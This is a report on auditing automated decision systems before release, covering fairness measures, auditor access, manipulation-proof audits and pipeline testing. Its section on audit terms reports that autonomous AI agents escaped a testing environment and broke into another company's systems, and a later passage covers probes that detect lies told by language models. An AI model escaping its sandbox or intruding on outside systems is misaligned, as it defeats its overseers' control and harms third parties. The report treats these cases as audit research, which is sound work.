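# Adversarial Auditing of Automated Decision Systems Before Deployment: Methods, Evidence and Regulatory Readiness

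## What is audited before release, and the measures used

An automated decision system is software that makes or materially influences decisions about people, together with the data, rules and staff around it. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers to screen job applicants, public agencies to grant benefits, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. An adversarial audit searches for a system's failures. This report covers audits done before the organisation under audit (the auditee) uses the system on real people.

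The data, rules and staff belong in the definition because they can change a decision as much as the model can. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to mugshots. Amazon and the testers disagreed about the confidence threshold, and an audit of the model alone could not have settled the dispute. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored the 99% threshold it recommends for public safety work. The testers had used the product's default of 80%, which they argued was closer to how police would use it.

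### How an audit differs from a developer's test and an impact assessment

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set in advance. A developer's own evaluation is usually less systematic. The team that built the model chooses the test data, typically records held back from the training dataset, and reports average accuracy. This is useful, but it mostly checks that the model does what its builders expected on the kind of data they expected. An auditor instead looks for applicants, settings or changes in the population that would make the system fail.

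An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation describes what a system is for, whom it could harm and what the organisation will do about those harms. Canada's federal government requires one before an automated decision system goes into production. Cen and Alur describe it, as of 2024, as a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. An agency could fill in the questionnaire without running the model, which is presumably why the Canadian directive has separate testing requirements. The completed form mainly helps an auditor decide what to investigate, since it shows which harms the organisation considered and which it left out.

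Some practitioners use the word "adversarial" more narrowly. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* uses it for audits by outsiders who have only restricted access to the system. Such audits can begin only after deployment, when the effects become visible. In the broader sense, the word describes the auditor's purpose, and the auditee may cooperate fully.

### From paired testers to algorithm audits

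Algorithm audits take their name and some of their logic from field experiments on discrimination. In spring 1977, about 300 Black and 300 white testers, in matched pairs, shopped for homes advertised in the newspapers of 40 US metropolitan areas. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), published by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), was the first formal report of a nationwide study of this kind.

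Ross describes how paired testing works in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*. The organisers match a white tester and a minority tester on age and appearance, assign them the same income and family status, and send them to ask about the same home under the same protocol. Each reports separately, and a third party compares the reports. The simplest measure, gross adverse treatment, is the share of tests in which the white tester fared better. Some of those differences arise by chance, for example because the testers met different agents on different days. Net adverse treatment therefore subtracts the share of tests in which the minority tester fared better.

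In the 1989 national housing study, the correction reduced the figure for unequal availability of advertised rentals to Black and white testers from 17.2% (gross) to 5.5% (net). Ross warns that the net figure can also mislead, because some of the subtracted cases may themselves be racial. For example, an agent might not show a white tester a home in a minority neighbourhood. One remedy is the "sandwich test", which adds a second white tester. Any difference in how the two white testers are treated can't be due to race, so it measures chance differences in treatment. Auditing a scoring model is often easier, because if the model always returns the same score for the same input, the auditor can change one field and attribute any change in the score to that field.

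Researchers tested employers the same way in 1989, sending about 150 pairs of Hispanic and white men in each of two cities, Chicago and San Diego, to apply for entry-level jobs. When both men were able to apply, only the white applicant got an interview 22% of the time (14% after subtracting the cases where only the Hispanic applicant got one). Later researchers sent written applications instead of people. In the best-known of these correspondence studies, as Vecchione and colleagues describe it, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four systematically varied résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements.

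Two weaknesses of this tradition matter for software. First, most studies cover only one stage of a longer process. Only 13 of the more than 100 hiring studies in a review cited by Vecchione and colleagues followed applicants as far as a job offer, although the review found substantial further discrimination after the first callback. The second weakness is more fundamental. Ross points out that paired testing cannot detect harm from a policy that a firm applies uniformly. A bank that refuses everyone with under five years of credit history will treat two matched testers identically, but may still turn away far more applicants from one group than from another. Automated systems apply policies very uniformly, so an auditor has to compare outcomes across whole groups as well as across matched pairs.

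*Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica article by Angwin, Larson, Mattu and Kirchner, made that kind of comparison famous. It used the records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to examine COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both races. Both sides were broadly right about the numbers, and their dispute shows why fairness measures need careful definitions.

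The ProPublica team could analyze only scores that courts had already received. Internal audit frameworks were meant to move auditing earlier. The most influential, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), proposed that a company's own auditors, separate from the product team, complete five stages before launch: scoping the audit, mapping the people and processes involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on whether to release the system at all.

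### The measures, worked through for one lender

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% of applicants from group B. These percentages are selection rates, the share of each group that gets the favourable decision. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so group B's is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75.

The other common measures compare decisions with outcomes, so they need a definition of a "positive". In lending, as with COMPAS, the positive is the bad event the model is meant to predict, here a default. A false positive is a rejected applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an approved applicant who defaults. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of applicants who would have repaid. The false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number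 who would have defaulted.

A model is calibrated for a group if, among the members of that group with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% default, and likewise for every other score. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lender's model gives only two scores, and that the lender approves applicants rated at 10% risk and rejects those rated at 50%. Suppose also that both scores match the true default rates in both groups. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the results are as follows.

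| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 10% | 10% |
| Default rate among rejected applicants, had they borrowed | 50% | 50% |
| Default rate in the whole group | 26% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 27% (200 of 740) | 40% (275 of 680) |
| False negative rate | 23% (60 of 260) | 14% (45 of 320) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but a member of group B who would have repaid is about 1.5 times as likely to be rejected as a similar member of group A. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between calibration and equal error rates. A calibrated score must be higher on average in the group where default is more common, and part of that extra predicted risk is assigned to people who would have repaid. A score therefore cannot be calibrated in every group and also have equal false positive and false negative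 rates across groups, unless the groups default at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved in slightly different forms.

The choice of measure partly determines whose concerns the audit addresses. The false positive rate measures how often creditworthy people are turned down, while calibration is closer to what the lender needs for pricing loans. An auditor should choose the measure before seeing results, because an organization being audited can usually find some measure on which its model looks good if it is free to choose afterwards.

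The lender can compute selection rates from its decisions alone. Every other row in the table depends on repayment, and the lender will never observe whether the 950 people it rejected would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for people who received one of the two decisions. It partly explains why regulators have relied on the impact ratio, including in New York City's audit law for hiring software.

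### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold for the impact ratio, 0.80, comes from the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). The invented lender is below this threshold and would need to approve 48% of group B to reach it, or 30 more of every 1,000 group B applicants.

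Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths puts the burden on the employer to validate the procedure, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance, but it is not conclusive. The EEOC text also says that a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, while a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If the lender had seen only 20 applicants from each group and approved 12 and 9, the ratio would again be 0.75, but one more approval in group B would raise it to 0.83.

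The ratio can also hide large disparities when approval rates are high. A lender that approves 98% of group A and 80% of group B passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though it rejects members of group B ten times as often. An auditor who reports the ratio should also report the underlying rates.

Under the guidelines, if the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, the agencies ordinarily won't ask the employer to examine its separate steps. A biased screening test could therefore escape attention if a later interview offset its effect.

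The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group in employment. They don't cover age, disability or lending, so a credit auditor who uses the 0.80 threshold does so by convention. The threshold's official standing is now weak even in employment. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, declares the guidelines unconstitutional on the ground that they threaten employers with liability for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them towards race-based decisions. The federal government's personnel agency, OPM, responded with a rule removing references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

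The EEOC plans to go further and rescind its interpretive guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission projected a final rescission for November 2026, effective January 2027. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute they interpret, still prohibits practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce that prohibition. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistical disparities as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. The impact ratio is therefore still worth computing, but the case for treating 0.80 as a federally backed pass mark has weakened.

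### Four components of an audit

The lender can see from an impact ratio of 0.75 that a gap exists, but not what caused it. Auditors look for the cause through pipeline probing. The pipeline is the full set of steps from choosing what to predict, through data and model, to the final decision, and the gap could enter at any of them. The model may have learned from records that understate group B's income. Or the model's scores may have been enough to produce equal approval rates, but loan officers overrode more of the rejections in group A. The table above would look the same in both cases, but the lender would need to fix different things.

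Subgroup stress tests look for disparities that group averages hide. A subgroup is part of the population defined by one or more characteristics, such as women over 60. If group B is half younger and half older applicants, its 45% approval rate could be 60% for the younger half and 30% for the older half. The younger half would then have parity with group A, while the older half would have an impact ratio of 0.50. The tests also check whether results hold under distribution shift, a difference between the population the lender tested on and the one that will apply.

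Neither exercise shows whether a rejected person has recourse, which is the ability to obtain a better decision by changing things within their power. Two lenders could have identical figures in every row of the table even if one rejects people mainly for card balances they could pay down within a year, while the other relies on features that no applicant can alter. Some of the second lender's rejections are then fixed predictions, meaning that no feasible change to the applicant's record would reverse them. Group statistics can't distinguish the two lenders because they describe only the decisions people received. Recourse certification is meant to establish, under stated assumptions, who has recourse.

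Monitoring can show whether the findings still hold once the system is in use, which testing before release cannot. Applicants change, the economy changes, staff learn to work around the software, and the developer ships updates. Monitoring also provides new evidence. As approved borrowers repay or default, the lender can check for the first time whether those its new model rated at 10% risk actually default about 10% of the time in both group A and group B.

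## Settling access and independence, and tying the audit to the model in use

Before running any of these tests, the auditor has to agree on terms with the organization being audited, which controls the system and often pays for the audit. Those terms largely determine what a clean result means.

### Terms to settle before testing

Cen and Alur sort auditors by their relationship to the auditee. Internal auditors work for the auditee. External auditors are independent firms that it hires, usually under a contract that fixes the scope. Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, take no money from it. A hired firm has a reason to be lenient with a client it hopes to keep, and other fields have rules to limit this. In the US and the UK, public bodies oversee financial auditors, and the EU's Digital Services Act bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more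 than ten consecutive years. Third-party auditors avoid this conflict of interest but often get the least access, and some work without the auditee's knowledge. A regulator could avoid this trade-off by choosing the auditor, guaranteeing access and charging the auditee for the audit.

A 2026 investigation at OpenAI shows how much the terms matter. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. They may well have answered those questions correctly,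 but readers can't infer much about anything else.

An agreement for a lender's audit should specify which failures count. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's hiring law leaves open whether its audits cover the software alone or the whole decision process. A lender faces the same choice between auditing the model's scores and auditing the outcomes applicants receive after loan officers have intervened. The agreement should also fix the measure, the pass mark and the auditor's right to publish results, including bad ones. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add that readers need to know the auditor's access and methods, since "no problems found" means little without them.

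Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis works like a legal presumption, which stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough, and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. Suppose an auditor submits 200 applications from each group to the lender's model, which approves 120 from group A and 90 from group B. The impact ratio is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.91. The interval includes the 0.80 threshold, so the evidence is too weak to overturn a presumption either way. The lender passes if the rules presume that it meets the threshold and fails if they presume a violation, so the regulator should choose the presumption before anyone sees the data.

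### What each form of access can reveal

Access to the trained model ranges from black-box to white-box. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers the data, code and documents related to the model.

| Form of access | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: submit inputs, see outputs | How the model treats any case the auditor submits, including invented ones | Failures on untried inputs; which component caused an output |
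| Grey-box: also some internal information, such as raw scores | How close a rejected applicant came to approval | Whatever the auditee withholds |
| White-box: all the model's parameters, and the ability to retrain it | How the model combines features; failures that a search guided by its internals can find | What the developers intended; faults in the data collection |
| Training data | Missing or under-represented groups; doubtful labels | How the finished model behaves |
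| Training procedure and system design | What the developers told the model to optimise; how the components connect | How the finished model behaves |
| Documents and internal test results | Known problems, planned uses, rules for staff | Anything the auditee never recorded |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss rare failures, and the findings depend heavily on which inputs they think of. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased.

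Cen and Alur treat black-box access to the trained model as the minimum for an audit. Developers can produce many different models from the same data or with the same training procedure, so only the trained model shows how the system will behave. Queries provide that evidence without exposing trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse the same test on any model that takes the same inputs. The hypothesis test helps determine how much more access the auditor needs. Once a regulator has fixed the presumption and the tolerable error rates, the auditor can use statistics to work out what evidence would overturn the presumption.

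The two positions are closer than they look, because Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot show intent or whether developers followed good practice. One of their examples shows how more access could help. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have questioned the weight at the start.

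The gap between them also depends on the system. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples involve large generative models, which accept almost any text and may have harmful abilities that appear only after further training. A credit model with 30 numerical inputs is much easier to explore through queries. For such a model, the lender's data and documents probably add more than its parameters do, because they show how the lender defined a default, whose records it left out and when staff may override a score. Where trade secrets are the obstacle to white-box access, Casper and colleagues suggest letting the auditor run any procedure on the model without being able to copy its parameters.

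### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how far one resource can replace another. They trained a neural network, which they call a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model's internals the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, which stood in for computing power.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, so that they knew every true gap. Raising the number of queries from 4 towards 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smaller probes. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and deeper access by only 1 to 3. The small gain from deeper access makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which black-box access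 already provides.

The results reversed when the probe's task was to judge whether a reported answer was the model's genuine response to a query. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe's AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it made. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and access to all three hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations) added about another 0.11. Full access therefore raised the average only to about 0.7, which is better than guessing but far too weak to support an accusation.

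The third task, detecting lies by four large language models, is less relevant to credit or hiring, but its results should caution anyone building automated audit tools. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds.

The exact exchange rates probably won't transfer to a real lender, because the fairness probe learned from more than 1,000 models whose true gaps the researchers knew, and no real auditor has such a set. The direction of the results is more useful. Auditors should negotiate first for more queries if they want to measure an impact ratio, but they need more than the model's outputs if they doubt that the answers are genuine.

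### Manipulation-proof estimation, and what no finite audit can guarantee

An auditee can give auditors different answers from those it gives the public. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the auditor has queried the model that will be deployed. The audited and deployed models can also differ without any intent to deceive, because developers update their systems. For example, Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation.

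Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, defined what it would take for an audit to survive a later change of model. Let h\* be the model that the company shows the auditor, and H the family of models it might use, such as all linear models. Let μ(h) be the property of interest, here the difference between two groups' approval rates under model h. The auditor queries h\* on a set of cases S and reports an estimate, m. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if, for every possible h\* in H,

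|μ(h) − m| ≤ ε for every h in H such that h(x) = h\*(x) for all x in S.

In words, the company may switch to any model in the family that agrees with all its earlier answers, and the true gap will still be within ε of the auditor's figure. The definition assumes that the auditor knows the family and the mix of applicants, and that the company stands by its earlier answers. The auditor can check the second assumption by asking again.

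An ordinary random sample needs about 1/ε² queries to estimate the gap for the model it queried, or about 10,000 for a margin of one percentage point, ignoring constants. Even then it may not be manipulation-proof. Yan and Zhang give an example in which a random sample covers half the cases and estimates the gap accurately, yet a replacement model consistent with the sampled answers could move the gap by up to 50 points. Choosing each query based on earlier answers can require far fewer queries for simple models. For linear models on well-behaved data, the number of queries grows with d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs and the same margin, that is about 90, ignoring constants. Yan and Zhang's optimal algorithm is too slow for practical use. Their practical version needs somewhat more queries, and the published test covered only linear models on two small datasets.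 Apparently no regulator has used it.

The advantage disappears for flexible models. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if a family of models can fit any pattern of decisions, no way of choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling, because the model's decision on one applicant then carries no information about its decision on any other. In their experiments on tabular data, the kind lenders use, models better able to fit arbitrary patterns were harder to audit robustly.

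In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated a lower bound on how much the gap could still increase after an audit. The bound is (N − B) ÷ s, where N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, B is the number of cases audited and s is the size of the larger group. For the lender with 1,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 60% and 45%, N is 850, because reversing any of the 400 rejections in group A or the 450 approvals in group B would widen the gap. If an auditor checks 400 cases, even the best-chosen 400, a replacement model that agrees with every audited answer could still widen the gap by 45 percentage points, from 15 to 60. To reduce the bound to zero, the auditor would have to check 850 of the 2,000 applicants, and new applicants keep arriving.

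This worst case assumes a model that can produce any pattern of decisions and a company that wants as much disparity as possible, whereas most lenders presumably want profit. When Verma and colleagues tested logistic regressions and neural networks, the achievable changes were consistently smaller than the bound. Larger audits reduced these changes but did not eliminate them. No finite set of queries can certify a flexible model that the company can still replace, so the other safeguards add secrecy, outside evidence or a binding commitment.

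### Hiding the test cases

In an oblivious audit, the auditee does not learn which cases count. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose a protocol with three steps:

1. The auditor and auditee agree on a large set of candidate cases, and the auditee records its model's decision on every one.
2. The auditor retrieves the decisions for a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that returns records from a database without revealing to its owner which ones the reader took.
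3. The auditor computes the fairness gap on that subset. It also compares some of the answers with check cases, for which it already knows the model's genuine output.

The protocol needs a cooperative auditee and a candidate set that resembles the real applicants, but it doesn't require any change to the model. It runs quickly and uses little bandwidth. Retrieving one record took about a millisecond from a small database and under four seconds from an 8-gibibyte one, where it transferred about 2.4 mebibytes.

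Godinot and colleagues calculated how likely an auditor with 50 check cases is to detect an auditee trying to hide half of its gap. On a credit card default dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, the chance of detection rose from 20% in an ordinary audit to 36% in an oblivious one. On COMPAS data, with race as the attribute, it rose from 68% to 90%. On a hate speech dataset in which one group made up only 8% of the cases, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

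These percentages come from a formula and assume an auditee so anxious to pass that it removes the gap across the whole candidate set. If the auditee is willing to accept roughly even odds of passing, the same formula gives almost no improvement over an ordinary audit. The paper describes the protocol as a proof of concept, and regulators should treat it as one.

### Evidence the auditee does not control

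An auditor can also compare the auditee's answers with private knowledge. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor secretly collects cases with known correct outcomes and sets a maximum plausible error rate, for instance that of the best available models. Answers with a higher error rate are suspect. The auditor needs a labelled dataset, but the auditee only has to answer queries. The method assumes that an honest auditee's model would stay under the error limit. The paper proves that the check gives no protection if the auditee knows what the auditor knows, so the auditor can't use a public benchmark dataset.

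The researchers simulated audits with up to 5,000 queries, using census data to predict employment and photographs of celebrities to predict features such as smiling. The amount of unfairness an auditee could hide fell to zero in only one of the four set-ups they highlight, which was recognising smiles. That task is easy, so the auditor could set a tight error limit. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, and an auditor would struggle to find outcomes for people whom lenders reject (the selective labels problem). This safeguard looks weak on its own for credit, and it too remains a research method.

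Comparison with independent records looks more practical. The auditor checks answers from the official audit interface against a source that the auditee cannot tailor to the auditor, such as the decisions that ordinary users see. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) allows for a known rate of innocent mismatches and flags an auditee only when the mismatches exceed what chance would explain. The auditor must estimate that rate from outside sources such as a census, because the check is worthless if the auditee supplies or influences the figure.

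The study simulated an income model that favoured men so strongly that its impact ratio was 0.24. It linked the two sources by guessing gender from first names, which worked 94.2% of the time. It reports a 70% chance of detecting a doctored interface with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, but its own detection formula gives close to 100% for the same inputs. A regulator should therefore not yet use either number to set a budget.

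People have used this kind of comparison outside simulations, though without the formal guarantees. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public interface. Before release, a system has made no public decisions to compare against, so an auditor can only reserve the right to make the comparison later or make it during a limited pilot.

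### Committing to a model

Cryptographic commitments address the risk that the auditee will switch models after the audit. The lender publishes a short code computed from its model and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the lender cannot later claim that it came from a different one. The lender then uses zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One proof shows that the committed model meets the auditor's standard. After release, a further proof with each decision shows that the same model produced it. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) applies this approach to calibration. Its protocol groups reference cases by predicted probability and alerts the auditor if the calibration error in any group exceeds a public threshold.

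The cryptography guarantees which model the auditor tested, but not that the test was a good one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were included because their papers envisage using public datasets but give too little detail for a full assessment. The schemes are vulnerable when the auditee knows the audit data before committing to a model. In one demonstration, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh cases from the same population. The paper recommends that the auditee commit first and that the auditor then test on fresh data independent of both the model and its training data. Auditors should also avoid reusing data that an auditee has already seen. These rules take little effort, and any audit can adopt them, with or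 without cryptography.

The proofs can require heavy computation and always need the auditee's active cooperation. In 2025 Garcia Bourrée and colleagues described such methods as still awaiting adoption. Secure hardware is another way to verify what ran, but then everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

A regulator could use a simpler version today if the lender agrees to deposit a sealed copy of its system with the auditor. The deposit should include the approval cut-off and the code that prepares applicants' data, since changing either can alter decisions even if the model stays the same. After release, the auditor reruns a random sample of logged applications through the sealed copy and checks whether the decisions match those in the logs. The logs come from the lender, so the auditor should also compare some of them with the decision letters that applicants received.

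## Testing the pipeline from the choice of target to the final decision

Once the auditor has a fixed copy of the system, they can look for the causes of the lender's impact ratio of 0.75, which could have arisen at any of seven stages.

| Stage | Failure to look for | Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts something convenient that tracks the real goal less well for some groups | Compare people with equal scores on another measure of the goal, group by group | Record of why developers chose the target; data on an alternative measure |
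| People in the data | Collection or cleaning leaves out more of one group | Count each group before and after every cleaning step | Raw data; cleaning code; figures on expected applicants |
| Labels | Recorded outcomes reflect unequal treatment by staff | Have reviewers relabel a sample without knowing anyone's group | Case files; labelling rules |
| Features | A permitted feature stands in for a protected trait | Rank features by how well they predict the trait, then retrain without the suspects | Training code; data that include the trait |
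| Training | Developers passed over an equally accurate model with a smaller gap | Retrain with other settings and compare gaps | Training code; results for rejected models |
| Cut-off | The chosen threshold widens the gap | Recompute every rate at other plausible thresholds | Raw scores; reasons for the threshold |
| Use by staff | Staff follow wrong outputs, or override them unevenly | Randomly vary the output that staff see on test cases | Logs of outputs, overrides, reasons and final decisions |

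### The target: an algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-documented case of a poorly chosen target comes from US healthcare. Hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used such algorithms at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome its developer had trained it to predict, and the patients' health records.

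The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

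The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Sick people usually cost more, so cost looked like a reasonable substitute for need. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and mistrust of the healthcare system.

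A test of predictive accuracy compares predictions with the target, so it can't show that the target is wrong. This algorithm would have passed even if an auditor had tested each race separately, because it was close to calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs later averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared scores with illness.

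The study's best-known result is that the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5% in a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the original study's researchers tested that change separately and found a smaller effect. They trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, whereas a real model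 has to predict them, which probably explains part of the difference.

Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions made the model moderately worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients it placed in the top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. But they accounted for more of the active chronic conditions, 14.8% compared with 10.5%.

The manufacturer reproduced the problem on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

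Even a sensible target can be expressed in different ways. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes research on US tax audits in which predicting the amount of misreported tax selected very different people from predicting whether the amount exceeded a threshold. A lender can similarly predict either how much money it will lose or whether a borrower will default. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that audits identify who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered. Keeping that record takes little effort, and an auditor can use it to decide which other targets to test.

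### Who is in the data, and where the labels came from

Suppose the lender deletes every past application with an empty employer field, and this removes 5% of group A's records but 25% of group B's. The auditor can detect the loss by counting records, but the best way to find out whether it matters is to retrain the model with another reasonable treatment of missing values. Black and colleagues reviewed research on medical data in which different ways of filling in missing values gave similar overall accuracy but different accuracy gaps between groups. Collecting more data may not solve the problem, since several studies in the same review found that larger datasets did not always reduce disparities.

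These checks require individual records, and privacy measures can make such records unreliable. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (*Access Denied*, 2025) simulated audits of two systems, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They found that anonymising the records or reducing the data in them could greatly increase error rates, even for a simple comparison between groups. An auditor who has to accept anonymised records should ask the auditee to compute a few of the same figures from the original records, under observation, to see how far the results differ.

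Labels are the recorded outcomes from which a model learns. Police data, for example, record arrests, not crimes, so a model trained on them partly predicts where police look. A lender's labels can also mislead. Suppose its collections staff gave late payers in group A an extra month before recording a default. Group B would then look riskier than it is, and an auditor who checked calibration against the same records would find nothing wrong. Independent reviewers could expose the problem by applying one written definition of default to a sample of payment histories. Relabelling would not solve the selective labels problem, which arises because the lender has no repayment records for applicants it rejected.

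The auditor should also ask whether measurement methods changed over time. The developers of Delhi's predictive policing system mapped the city inconsistently, partly because the police department's licence for its mapping software expired.

### Features that stand in for protected traits

A proxy feature is one that developers are allowed to use but that carries information about a protected trait, as a postcode often does about race. If a model's approval rates differ between groups, its features must carry some information about group membership, so the auditor has to find out which ones do and whether the lender needs them. Income may predict both race and repayment, while the name of an applicant's college may add little beyond what income already shows.

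Ranking features by how well they predict the trait therefore identifies only possible proxies. The auditor then retrains the model without them and compares its gap and accuracy with those of the original. Removing possible proxies one at a time can mislead, because a model without the postcode may get the same information from the name of a school. Black and colleagues list several tools that can shorten the search. One finds proxies in regression models. Another, FlipTest, identifies features that may explain different outcomes for two populations, though it does not establish cause.

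The lender Upstart went through such a search. In 2020 it agreed with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax to an investigation of its lending model, which used information about applicants' education. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants. They built models from many combinations of features and measured the disparity in each. One model had a smaller disparity but performed somewhat worse, and it remained unclear whether it would legally count as an adequate replacement. The search took so long that Upstart updated its model before the investigators finished. Black and colleagues think that searching the whole pipeline, instead of features alone, might have found a better model sooner, which is plausible but was not tested on Upstart's system.

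### Training choices and the cut-off

Developers usually train many models and keep one. The auditor should ask for the results of the others, because models with nearly the same accuracy can have quite different gaps between groups. One setting to vary is regularisation, which penalises complexity. Regularisation affected fairness more than any other setting in one set of experiments that Black and colleagues reviewed, and stronger regularisation gave fairer models.

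Some developers add a constraint that forces error rates to match across groups. If the labels are biased, the constraint can widen the gap in error rates it was meant to close, so the auditor should check the labels before giving the developers credit for it.

Changing the cut-off can change the impact ratio even if the model stays the same. Suppose the lender's approved applicants fall into two risk bands, and the safer band contains 300 of the 600 approved in group A and 150 of the 450 approved in group B. If the lender approves only the safer band, the approval rates become 30% and 15%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.50. An auditor who tests only the current cut-off would miss this, and lenders often tighten their criteria when the economy weakens.

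### Robust adversarial testing

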